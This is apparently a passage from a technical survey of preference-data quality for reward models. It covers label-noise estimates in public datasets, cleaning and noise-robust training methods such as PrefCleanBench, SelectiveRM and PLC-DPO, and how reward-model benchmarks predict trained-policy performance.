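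The best pairs to label also depend on whose preferences the data should represent. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study models that predict the choices of particular people and are more accurate for some than for others. Let q be the labelling model's predicted probability that a person prefers response A, and m the average prediction of three stronger models. The expected squared error that a human label would remove is

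m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q²

If q is 0.9 and the stronger models agree, the expected error is 0.09. If the models average 0.4, the expected error is 0.49, so asking the person is over five times as valuable. The method then gives more weight to people whose preferences the current labels represent poorly. With the main setting in the experiments, the same small improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.7 as for someone whose labels score 0.9.

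With simulated human labels on 20% of pairs, the trained policies recovered 75 to 86% of the difference between using only model labels and using only true labels. The simulated labels came from invented profiles with synthetic preferences, which models may predict more easily than real ones. The method also relies on the stronger models to reveal the weaker one's errors, so it misses errors that all of them share.

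Whatever the routing rule, a developer also needs human labels on a random sample of the pairs left to the model judge, because the judge's error rate on the doubtful pairs that people label is a poor guide to its error rate on the rest. The same kind of sample is needed for the pairs that a filter discards. Sorting the sample's disagreements between people and the judge by topic and length can reveal a consistent bias that the routing rule missed.

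## Finding and treating wrong labels in a finished dataset

Many developers train on preference datasets that somebody else collected, so they can't retrain the labellers or rewrite the instructions. They can still look for labels that seem wrong and decide whether to keep, remove or reverse them. They can also use a training loss that tolerates some errors.

### Estimates of noise in public datasets

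*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives the share of labels that Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, flagged in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
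| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |

Cleanlab uses confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. In the method's basic form, a classifier trained only on other items predicts the probability of each label for an item. The threshold for each label is the average probability that the classifier gives that label across the items that carry it. Cleanlab flags an item if the probability of a different label is above that label's threshold. For example, if items labelled "good" have an average probability of 0.8 of being good, Cleanlab flags an item labelled "bad" if the classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being good.

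A flag therefore means only that the classifier disagrees with the label, and the classifier may be wrong. If it learned nothing, its probabilities would scatter around 0.5 whatever the label, so both thresholds would be about 0.5. Cleanlab would then flag about half of the items even if every label were correct, which is close to the figure for SHP.

The classifier probably had a nearly impossible task on HH-RLHF. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of items checked, which suggests that the classifier was given each response alone and had to predict whether it was "chosen" or "rejected". But the label only records which response in a pair was better. If labellers always choose the better of two randomly drawn responses, a response that is better than a share u of all responses is chosen with probability u, and the average u among chosen responses is 2/3. Even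 if the classifier could measure u perfectly, Cleanlab would flag rejected responses with u above 2/3 and chosen ones with u below 1/3. These make up 11% of the items, although all their labels are correct.

The labels for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF apparently came from dividing scores for single responses into high and low. Such labels are easier to predict from one response, so the table doesn't show that HH-RLHF has eleven times as many errors as HelpSteer. A low figure is also weak evidence of quality, because the classifier can learn a consistent bias from the labels, as the reward model in RLTHF can, and Cleanlab would then flag few of the resulting errors.

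### Checking labels against a reward model

A reward model trained on other data can score both responses in a pair, which avoids the problem of judging one response alone. Djuhera and colleagues did this with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement between the scores and the labels was higher in a dataset of coding tasks, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easier to recognise. For UltraFeedback, the disagreement of 20 to 30% is three to five times the share that Cleanlab flagged.

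This check can't separate the labels' errors from the reward model's. If the labels are wrong with probability e, the reward model is wrong with probability m, and the errors are independent, the two agree with probability

(1 − e)(1 − m) + em

The table shows what an agreement rate of 75% could mean.

| Reward model is wrong | Labels are wrong | Disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
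| 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 8% | 27% |
| 15% | 14% | 49% |
| 10% | 19% | 68% |

A developer who reversed every disputed label would damage the dataset in the first two cases and improve it in the last.

Djuhera and colleagues used the check as one of several filters to build UltraMix, a mixture of pairs from five public datasets. The first version kept pairs that had a good or excellent prompt, were not "very easy", and passed the check. The chosen response also had to score above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for the coding dataset. After filtering and removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO. Training on these pairs gave lower scores on coding and following instructions than training on TuluDPO, so they added 17,000 maths and coding pairs that passed the check. They then added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high-scoring responses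 but only average prompts. The scores below are averages over 14 tests.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| First version of UltraMix | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more maths and coding | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With more information and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version of UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested. For Llama, adding pairs back improved the score by 1.9 points, compared with 0.2 for the first version, which suggests that the original filter had removed many useful pairs. UltraMix also draws on four other datasets and has better prompts, so its gain over TuluDPO doesn't measure the harm from wrong labels.

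### Methods compared in PrefCleanBench

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Most of the methods find suspect pairs and then either remove them or flip their labels.

| Way of finding suspect pairs | A pair is suspect if |
|---|---|
| Judge model | GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher |
| Reward gap | Its average gap, across eight models trained on the same dataset, is among the lowest 10 to 40% |
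| Majority vote | At least four of six public reward models score the rejected response higher |
| Unanimous vote | All six score the rejected response higher |
| Prompt tags | Its prompt isn't among the 6,000 selected for complexity or diversity with InsTag |
| Instruction-following difficulty | The prompt does too little, or too much, to make the response predictable |

The last method divides the response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A ratio above 1 means the prompt doesn't help the model predict the response, and a very low ratio suggests that the model can already do the task. One variant compares the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

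The reward gap method finds labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset, so it tends to miss biases found throughout it. Public reward models can reveal such biases but have biases of their own. The prompt tags are not based on the labels.

To test each method, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets, first by imitating the chosen responses and then with DPO. A separate reward model, URM, scored the trained models' responses. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

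| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Judge model, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
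| Judge model, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Most complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most reward models rejected raised the average score on all four datasets. Flipping the labels on those pairs instead lowered it on three and halved it on PKU-SafeRLHF. Voting is fairly cheap. Scoring all of HH-RLHF with the six reward models took less than six hours on four H200 graphics processors, while GPT-4o cost about $350.

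Some of the gains from cleaning, however, could come from better prompts or a different mix of topics rather than from removing wrong labels. The pairs that all six models reject are part of the majority-vote set, and their labels should be among the most likely to be wrong. Yet removing only those pairs nearly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, while removing the whole majority-vote set raised it by a third. Keeping only the most complex prompts also helped on HH-RLHF, although this method discards most of the dataset without considering the labels.

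Voting may beat a single judge because one model's mistakes count for less. This seems likelier than Yeh and Li's explanation, which is that pairs of two harmful responses get mixed votes and so are more likely to be removed. Under their rule, mixed votes seem to make removal less likely. If six reward models vote independently and at random on such a pair, at least four reject the label 34% of the time, whereas a single judge that picks at random rejects it half the time.

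### The scoring model and the removal rates

A policy trained on pairs selected using reward models will probably score well with a similar reward model. URM isn't one of the six voting models, but it may share training data or biases with them. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. With OffsetBias, majority-vote removal improved the results on all four datasets. With QRM, which is related to one of the voting models, removal slightly lowered the UltraFeedback score (from 0.563 to 0.560), where URM had shown a small gain, but still improved the results on the other three datasets.

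The benefit also varies with the policy. Across four other base models, removal by majority vote always raised scores on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered them in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The evidence for removal is much stronger on the first two datasets.

GPT-4o also compared 200 answers from each policy with those from the policy trained on the original data. Policies trained after majority-vote removal won or tied in 65 to 77% of these comparisons. Counting ties as successes inflates these figures, because two equally good policies that tie 20% of the time would each win or tie 60% of the time. People largely agreed with GPT-4o's judgements on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, but this is a small sample from one dataset.

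Yeh and Li tried four removal rates for the reward gap method and reported the best result for each dataset. Voting has no such setting, so this choice favoured the reward gap method, which still did worse. The scores at each rate suggest how much chance affects the results.

| Share removed by reward gap | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
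| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

On HH-RLHF, the score falls, rises and falls again as the rate increases, and on HelpSteer2 it drops sharply at 10% and then recovers. Differences of a few tenths could easily be due to chance. Yeh and Li put the best rate at 20 to 30%, but on UltraFeedback every rate lowers the score. A developer should choose the rate on one set of prompts and report the result on another.

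### When to keep, remove or flip

Suppose a share q of the flagged pairs have wrong labels. Count +1 for a pair that pushes training in the right direction and −1 for a pair that pushes it in the wrong one. The average signal per flagged pair is

keep: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

remove: 0

flip: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Keeping the pairs is best if q is below 0.5, and flipping them is best if it is above. Removal is never better than both, but it won in PrefCleanBench. One possible reason is that some pairs are harmful whichever way the label points, such as those with two poor responses. Let a be the share of flagged pairs with wrong labels, b the share with right labels and d the share of harmful pairs, each of which costs h. The signals become

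keep: b − a − hd

remove: 0

flip: a − b − hd

Suppose a group of flagged pairs contains a wrong labels, b right labels and d pairs that do harm whether they are kept or flipped. If each correct label adds 1 to the total, each incorrect label subtracts 1 and each harmful pair subtracts h, then removing the whole group is best when hd is larger than the difference between a and b. For example, 100 flagged pairs might include 45 wrong labels, 25 right labels and 30 harmful pairs, with h = 1. Keeping them all gives a total of −50, flipping them all gives −10 and removing them all gives 0, so removal is best even though wrong labels are much more common than right ones.

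Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by majority vote. Many of the prompts were bare greetings, vague questions or requests for product descriptions without any product data, and the responses were generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct. The prompts were generally clearer in 50 pairs that the vote had kept.

Skywork-Reward-V2, by contrast, reported a benefit from putting discarded pairs back with their labels reversed. In the project's human check, described above, people agreed with 92% of the labels reversed by its two best reward models, so flipping had a signal of about 0.84. People agreed with only 61% of the labels reversed by an older model based on Gemma, for a signal of 0.22. PrefCleanBench's voters include an earlier Skywork model based on Gemma, possibly the same one. If the voters were about as accurate on the benchmark's datasets as the older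 model was in the human check, a modest share of harmful pairs would have been enough to make flipping worse than removal.

The two projects also trained different kinds of model. Skywork trained a reward model, which can learn from two poor responses if the label puts them in the right order. In PrefCleanBench, the policy first learned to imitate the chosen responses, so flipping such a pair replaced one poor example with another. Flipping did help on HH-RLHF, perhaps because more of its flagged labels were wrong. These explanations are untested because nobody measured q in PrefCleanBench.

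A developer can measure q by having people judge about 200 flagged pairs without seeing the original labels, and letting them mark a pair as unusable. If 130 of 200 labels are wrong, q is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 71%. Estimating q separately for each topic and each number of votes is useful, because pairs rejected by all six models may need a different treatment from pairs rejected by four. When q is well below 100%, a soft label is safer than a flip. With q = 0.65, the developer would record a 65% preference for the response originally rejected. Some disputed labels may also reflect a minority's real preference, which would be lost if the labels were removed or flipped.

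### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Instead of changing the dataset, a developer can change the training loss. Let L₊ be the ordinary loss for the recorded preference, −log σ(gap), and L₋ the loss for the opposite one, −log σ(−gap). If each label flips with a known probability e, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e)L₊ − eL₋] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, take a pair for which L₊ is the loss for the true preference. The label is right with probability 1 − e, which gives the loss above, and wrong with probability e, which gives the same formula with L₊ and L₋ exchanged. In the average over both cases, the L₋ terms cancel and leave

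[(1 − e)² − e²]L₊ / (1 − 2e) = L₊

The average loss is therefore the same as with clean labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied this correction to DPO, as described earlier.

The correction can work badly on individual pairs. With ordinary DPO, the push to widen a pair's gap fades to zero as the gap grows, but with the corrected loss it never falls below e / (1 − 2e), which is 0.33 at e = 0.2. The formula relies on wrong labels elsewhere in the data to counteract this push, but a large model may fit each pair almost separately and keep widening the gaps.

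The flip rate is also hard to estimate. For UltraFeedback, Cleanlab suggests 6%, while the reward model check suggests up to 30%. A single rate also fits poorly if errors are more common on close pairs. If the flip rate is 5% on clear pairs and 35% on close ones, and the developer corrects for the average of 20%, the remaining signal is 0.9 on clear pairs and 0.3 on close ones. The correction divides both by 0.6, giving 1.5 and 0.5, so the loss gives clear pairs three times as much weight as close ones.

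In PrefCleanBench, this form of DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Majority-vote removal raised its HH-RLHF score to 5.39, still below ordinary DPO's score without cleaning. The published training settings omit the flip rate used in the correction, and an unsuitable rate could explain the result.

### Losses for noise that varies between pairs

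SelectiveRM, the method proposed in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, leaves suspect items out during training. It works on labels for single responses. At each step, it matches the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions, and the cost of matching label i with prediction j is

cost = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + loss(label i, prediction j)

where z is an embedding of the prompt and response. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the prediction fits the label. If a response is labelled "bad" but the model predicts "good" for all similar responses, every possible match is expensive. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data, chosen to keep the total cost as low as possible, and trains only on the matched items. That share is 1 minus the noise rate estimated with Cleanlab, so for SHP it would leave out almost half of the data.

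The main experiment reversed 20% of the training labels. The table shows the reward model's mean squared error on unchanged test labels, where lower is better.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best earlier method (ILDE) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
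| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving out labels that fit the predictions badly. Comparing similar texts adds little on two of the three datasets.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, keep every pair but change how it affects the policy. At each training step, their method compares a pair's reward gap under the current policy with the average of recent gaps. Let z be the difference, measured in standard deviations. Leaving out adjustable settings, the method divides the pair's weight among three possibilities in proportion to

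label right: exp(z)

label wrong: exp(−z)

no clear preference: exp(−|z|)

The first part of the weight goes to the ordinary DPO loss, the second to the loss with the label reversed, and the third to a loss that discourages large gaps in either direction. At z = −2, for example, the reversed-label loss gets 96% of the weight. Training starts with ordinary DPO because early gaps contain little information, and later corrections count for more when one possibility is clearly the most likely.

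Because z is relative to other pairs, the method can treat a label as wrong even when the policy agrees with it. If recent gaps average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has z = −1.5, and the opposite label gets 91% of the weight. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels in a dataset, the method gave 26.5% of the total weight to opposite labels. Errors already in the data may explain some of the difference, and the researchers warn that the weights aren't probabilities that a label is wrong.

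Policies trained with PLC-DPO beat those trained with ordinary DPO in an average of 60.5% of comparisons across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, as judged by a reward model. The next-best method beat ordinary DPO in 55.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged some of the answers instead, the win rate of a Qwen 2.5-7B policy fell from 76.9% to 61.3% on one test and from 61.4% to 56.8% on another. When PLC-DPO was not allowed to reverse labels, a smaller Qwen policy's average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6%.

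### Why random flips flatter these methods

Researchers often test methods for finding or treating wrong labels by reversing labels at random, so that they know which ones are wrong. Cho and colleagues reversed up to 30% of labels. At 30%, PLC-DPO still won 62% of comparisons, though the test had only 80 prompts. The main tests in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* apparently use the same reversal rates for easy and difficult items, although SelectiveRM is meant for noise that varies between them.

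Random flips are easier to find than real errors because many of the flips fall on clear pairs, where one response is much better than the other. In a simple example, a dataset has 500 clear pairs with a true quality gap of 3 points and 500 close pairs with a gap of 0.5 points. A reward model estimates each gap with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a filter flags pairs whose chosen response scores at least 1 point below the rejected one. The table compares two ways of distributing 200 wrong labels among these pairs.

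| Wrong labels | Wrong labels found | Right labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on clear pairs, 100 on close pairs | 129 (64%) | 27 |
| 10 on clear pairs, 190 on close pairs | 68 (34%) | 21 |

The filter finds only about half as many wrong labels when they are concentrated on close pairs. Errors that correlate with a feature are even harder to find, because a model trained on the labels learns the same bias. SelectiveRM shares this weakness, because similar responses with the same labeling mistake make each other's labels look correct. The paper acknowledges that systematic noise could break its assumption.

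Results on real disagreement are less favourable. On MultiPref, PLC-DPO gave "no clear preference" an average weight of 0.081 for pairs on which labellers agreed and 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to identify divisive pairs reliably. A more realistic test would use ordinary human labels that experts later checked, so that the errors have their natural pattern. Yeh and Li propose a benchmark of this kind, with verified labels for part of the data, which would measure how many wrong labels each method finds and how many correct ones it wrongly flags.

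## Measuring what each stage contributes

An indicator such as agreement between labellers describes one stage of collection, but it doesn't show how much that stage improves the trained model. To find out, a developer has to change the stage, retrain the model and compare the results.

### Changing one stage at a time

To test a response filter, for example, a developer builds two datasets from the same prompts and candidate responses, one with the filter and one without. The same labellers judge both under the same instructions. If the filtered dataset has 30,000 pairs, the other needs 30,000 too, drawn at random from all the candidates, so that dataset size doesn't affect the comparison. The developer then trains the same base model on each dataset with the same settings. Each training needs to be repeated with several random seeds, because scores vary slightly between runs even on identical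 data.

The test set must not come from pairs that passed the filter, because they resemble the filtered training data and would favour models trained on it. The safest approach is to set aside a random sample of prompts before any screening and have careful people label responses to them. The judge model that filtered the training pairs should not label the test pairs.

A stage's contribution also depends on which other stages are in place. In this invented example, the figures are a reward model's accuracy:

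| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without human review | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| With human review | 70.0% | 70.5% |

The filter adds 3 points when nobody reviews the pairs but only 0.5 when people do, because the reviewers catch most of the same bad pairs. Removing only the filter from the full process would lower the score by 0.5 points, and removing only the review would lower it by 1.5, although together they add 4.5. Testing every combination of four stages takes 16 datasets, so most developers can only remove one stage at a time.

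Retraining is expensive, so it makes sense to start with the stage whose indicator looks worst.

| Stage | Main indicator | What a bad value suggests | What to inspect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Effective number of categories | Screening removed whole topics | Discarded prompts in the topics that shrank |
| Generating responses | Share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer | A style shortcut | Wins per source model, and formatting within each topic |
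| Filtering pairs | Share of good pairs among the discards | A strict threshold or a biased judge | Discards by topic and score difference |
| Human labelling | Pass rate on golden questions | Guessing, fatigue or unclear instructions | Results by labeller, hour and vendor |
| Combining labels | Weighted kappa before any selection | Mistakes, ambiguous prompts or different tastes | Repeated items and written reasons |
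| Labelling by models | Agreement with people on a random sample | A bias in the judge model | Disagreements by topic and length |
| Cleaning the finished dataset | Share of flagged labels that are wrong | A filter that removes good labels | Flagged pairs by topic and number of votes |

### Hu and colleagues' comparison

Hu and colleagues compared two points in their four-stage process. They trained one reward model on about 54,000 pairs that had passed GPT-4's filter, and another on the roughly 30,000 that remained after human review. They did this with base models of 13 and 65 billion parameters and measured accuracy on four public datasets.

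| Base model and training data | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI Summarize | Stanford SHP | WebGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, filtered | 68.7 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| 13B, human-reviewed | 69.6 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| 65B, filtered | 69.9 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
| 65B, human-reviewed | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 71.4 |

Human review raised seven of the eight scores with little more than half the data, so the gain can't come from a larger dataset. The exception was on WebGPT, a dataset of answers to questions, where the 65B reward model's accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues also had the reward models choose among up to 50 answers to each question in AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language answers, and report that the models trained on reviewed data chose better ones.

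The reviewers judged the pairs again and also discarded nearly half of them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each step contributed. The labels on the filtered pairs presumably came from GPT-4's scores. Training on the 30,000 retained pairs with GPT-4's labels would separate the effect of new labels from the effect of discarding pairs.

Hu and colleagues didn't test the prompt, response and filtering stages separately, so their results cover only the fourth stage. The results also have no error bars.

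### How many test pairs a comparison needs

A difference of one point is small compared with the random error in most test sets. If two models each have an accuracy of about 70%, measured on separate samples of n pairs, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, n has to be 4 × 0.42 / 0.01², or 16,800 pairs for each model.

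Comparing two models takes fewer pairs when both are scored on the same ones, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share s of the n pairs, the standard error of the difference is about √(s/n). A one-point difference equals two standard errors at 4,000 pairs if s is 10%, and at 8,000 if s is 20%. With that many pairs, a true one-point difference would still reach two standard errors only half the time, since chance lowers the measured difference as often as it raises it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many pairs.

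By the same calculation, if s is 10%, confirming the 0.6-point fall on WebGPT would take about 11,000 shared pairs, so the fall could easily be chance. The seven gains are stronger evidence together than separately. If review had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of eight would rise only 3.5% of the time. But all eight comparisons come from the same two datasets, so they aren't independent.

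Accuracy also needs a large test set to show small improvements in label quality. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. If a cleaning step corrected all those labels, the models trained before and after cleaning would have to be compared on about 5,000 shared test pairs for the gain to reach two standard errors. The average reward gap fell more steadily than accuracy as the flip rate rose, so it is worth reporting both when the base model and training settings are the same.

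### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels contain errors too, which puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. Let a be the share of pairs on which the reward model is right, and e the flip rate of the test labels. By the formula given earlier for agreement between a reward model and the labels, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a model's true accuracy is a = 0.9 and a fraction e = 0.25 of the test labels are randomly flipped, its measured accuracy is 0.675 + 0.025 = 70%. A perfect model would score only 75%. If a quarter of the labels in Hu and colleagues' tests were flipped this way, their averages of 70.4% and 71.4% would mean true accuracies of about 91% and 93%.

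Random flips at rate e also multiply the measured difference in accuracy between two models by (1 − 2e). At a flip rate of 0.25, true accuracies of 88% and 90% become measured accuracies of 69% and 70%. Telling the models apart at two standard errors takes about 2,000 pairs per model with clean labels and 17,000 with noisy ones, if the samples are independent. Paying for several careful labels on each test pair can therefore be cheaper than buying a much larger test set.

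A reward model that shares errors with the test labels can outscore a more accurate model. Suppose a quarter of the test labels are wrong because labellers favoured longer responses. A model that is right on 90% of pairs, regardless of length, agrees with 70% of the test labels. A second model, which has learned the labellers' bias, is right on 85% of the correctly labelled pairs and repeats 60% of the labellers' mistakes. It agrees with 79% of the test labels, although it is right on only 74% of all pairs.

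*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports label errors in ten standard machine learning test sets. In two of them, the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, larger models did better than smaller ones on the mislabelled images when scored against the original labels, but worse when scored against the corrected ones. If the share of errors had been slightly higher, the wrong model would have scored best on the original labels.

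### From held-out labels to the trained policy

Of the ways to measure the end result, checking accuracy on held-out labels takes the fewest resources, and training and evaluating a policy is the most direct. Published benchmarks and best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, fall between them in both respects.

| Measure | What it tests | Main weakness |
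|---|---|---|
| Held-out labels | Agreement with labels from the same collection | They share the training data's biases |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly, picking one correct response out of four | The responses come from other models |
| RM-Bench | Ranking responses that vary in style and length | It reuses prompts from the original RewardBench |
| JudgeBench | Picking the objectively correct response | It doesn't cover taste or tone |
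| Best-of-N | The quality of the response the reward model picks | The policy can't learn to exploit the reward model's errors |
| Trained policy | The result the developer wants | It is expensive and depends on the training settings |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how these measures relate. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. In five of them, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

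For the best-of-N comparison, a Tülu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models that scored higher on its benchmark gave larger best-of-N gains on code and maths.

The link to trained policies was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, that model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

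| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine based on Tülu models, with the policy's training prompts in their data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three based on Tülu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two based on Tülu, trained on data with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

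RewardBench 2 scores separated out the reward models trained on reversed labels, but didn't rank the good ones by how well their policies performed. Among the first nine, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's score is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores, but the policies trained with them were little better than the starting point.

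Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. The Llama-based reward models were good at picking among the starting policy's responses, so their problems probably began as training changed the policy. Comparisons between stages avoid this complication if every reward model has the same base. Even then, a better filter could raise the benchmark score by ten points and leave the policy unchanged.

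*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results, and that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. *R-Align* (2026) reports an extreme case with two judge models that had similar benchmark scores. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

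### Evidence from human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested how people judged language models trained with nine different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's scores determined the chosen response, and the rejected one came from a random position in its ranking. The team trained the Llama model with DPO on each of the nine datasets, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies through Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models.

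The policies' ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The untrained Llama model scored 1178, slightly above four of the nine trained policies, though the differences were within the margin of error.

The best predictor of these ratings was plain accuracy on an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers, like those in JudgeBench, predicted them less well. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is a reason to report accuracy by topic as well as overall when comparing stages.

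The overall correlation of 0.77 is imprecise, because with nine models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many possible predictors, which tends to make the best one look stronger than it is. The accuracy test and the final votes came from the same website, so both reflect its users' tastes.

### Why the original RewardBench stopped being informative

In the same experiment, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with lower user ratings. Malik and colleagues' results suggest a similar problem, since the five reward models with the highest RewardBench scores (87.1 to 89.3) all produced worse policies than the nine good Tülu-based reward models, which scored between 76.2 and 85.9.

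The leading reward models had little room left to improve on the original RewardBench, and they score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. Developers had probably also tuned their models to the original test. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves, and they interpreted this as a sign of such tuning. The original test also took its prompts from existing evaluations, so developers could easily have seen them.

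Accuracy on fixed pairs may also fail to predict how a reward model behaves during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model made responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable and gave better results.

### Errors that matter to the policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why two reward models with equal accuracy can train different policies. In a simplified case, where learning about one response doesn't affect others, training raises a response's score within the policy at a rate of

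probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

A reward model error on a response that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect on training. Some errors even help. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre response (reward 0.6) half the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time, and worthless ones (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.31. The mediocre response gains probability at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.31) = 0.145, and the excellent one at only 0.01 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.007, so training first shifts the policy toward the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response 0, only the excellent one would gain probability.

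Shang and colleagues weighted ranking errors by how much they should harm training. This measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. The proofs assume a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a real language model, but they support testing reward models on the policy's own responses, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also recommends. A labelling stage that corrects errors only on responses the policy never generates can raise benchmark accuracy without improving the policy.

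### Comparing whole datasets

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposes three measures for comparing preference datasets without training a policy. Two require only small reward models, and the third requires only embeddings.

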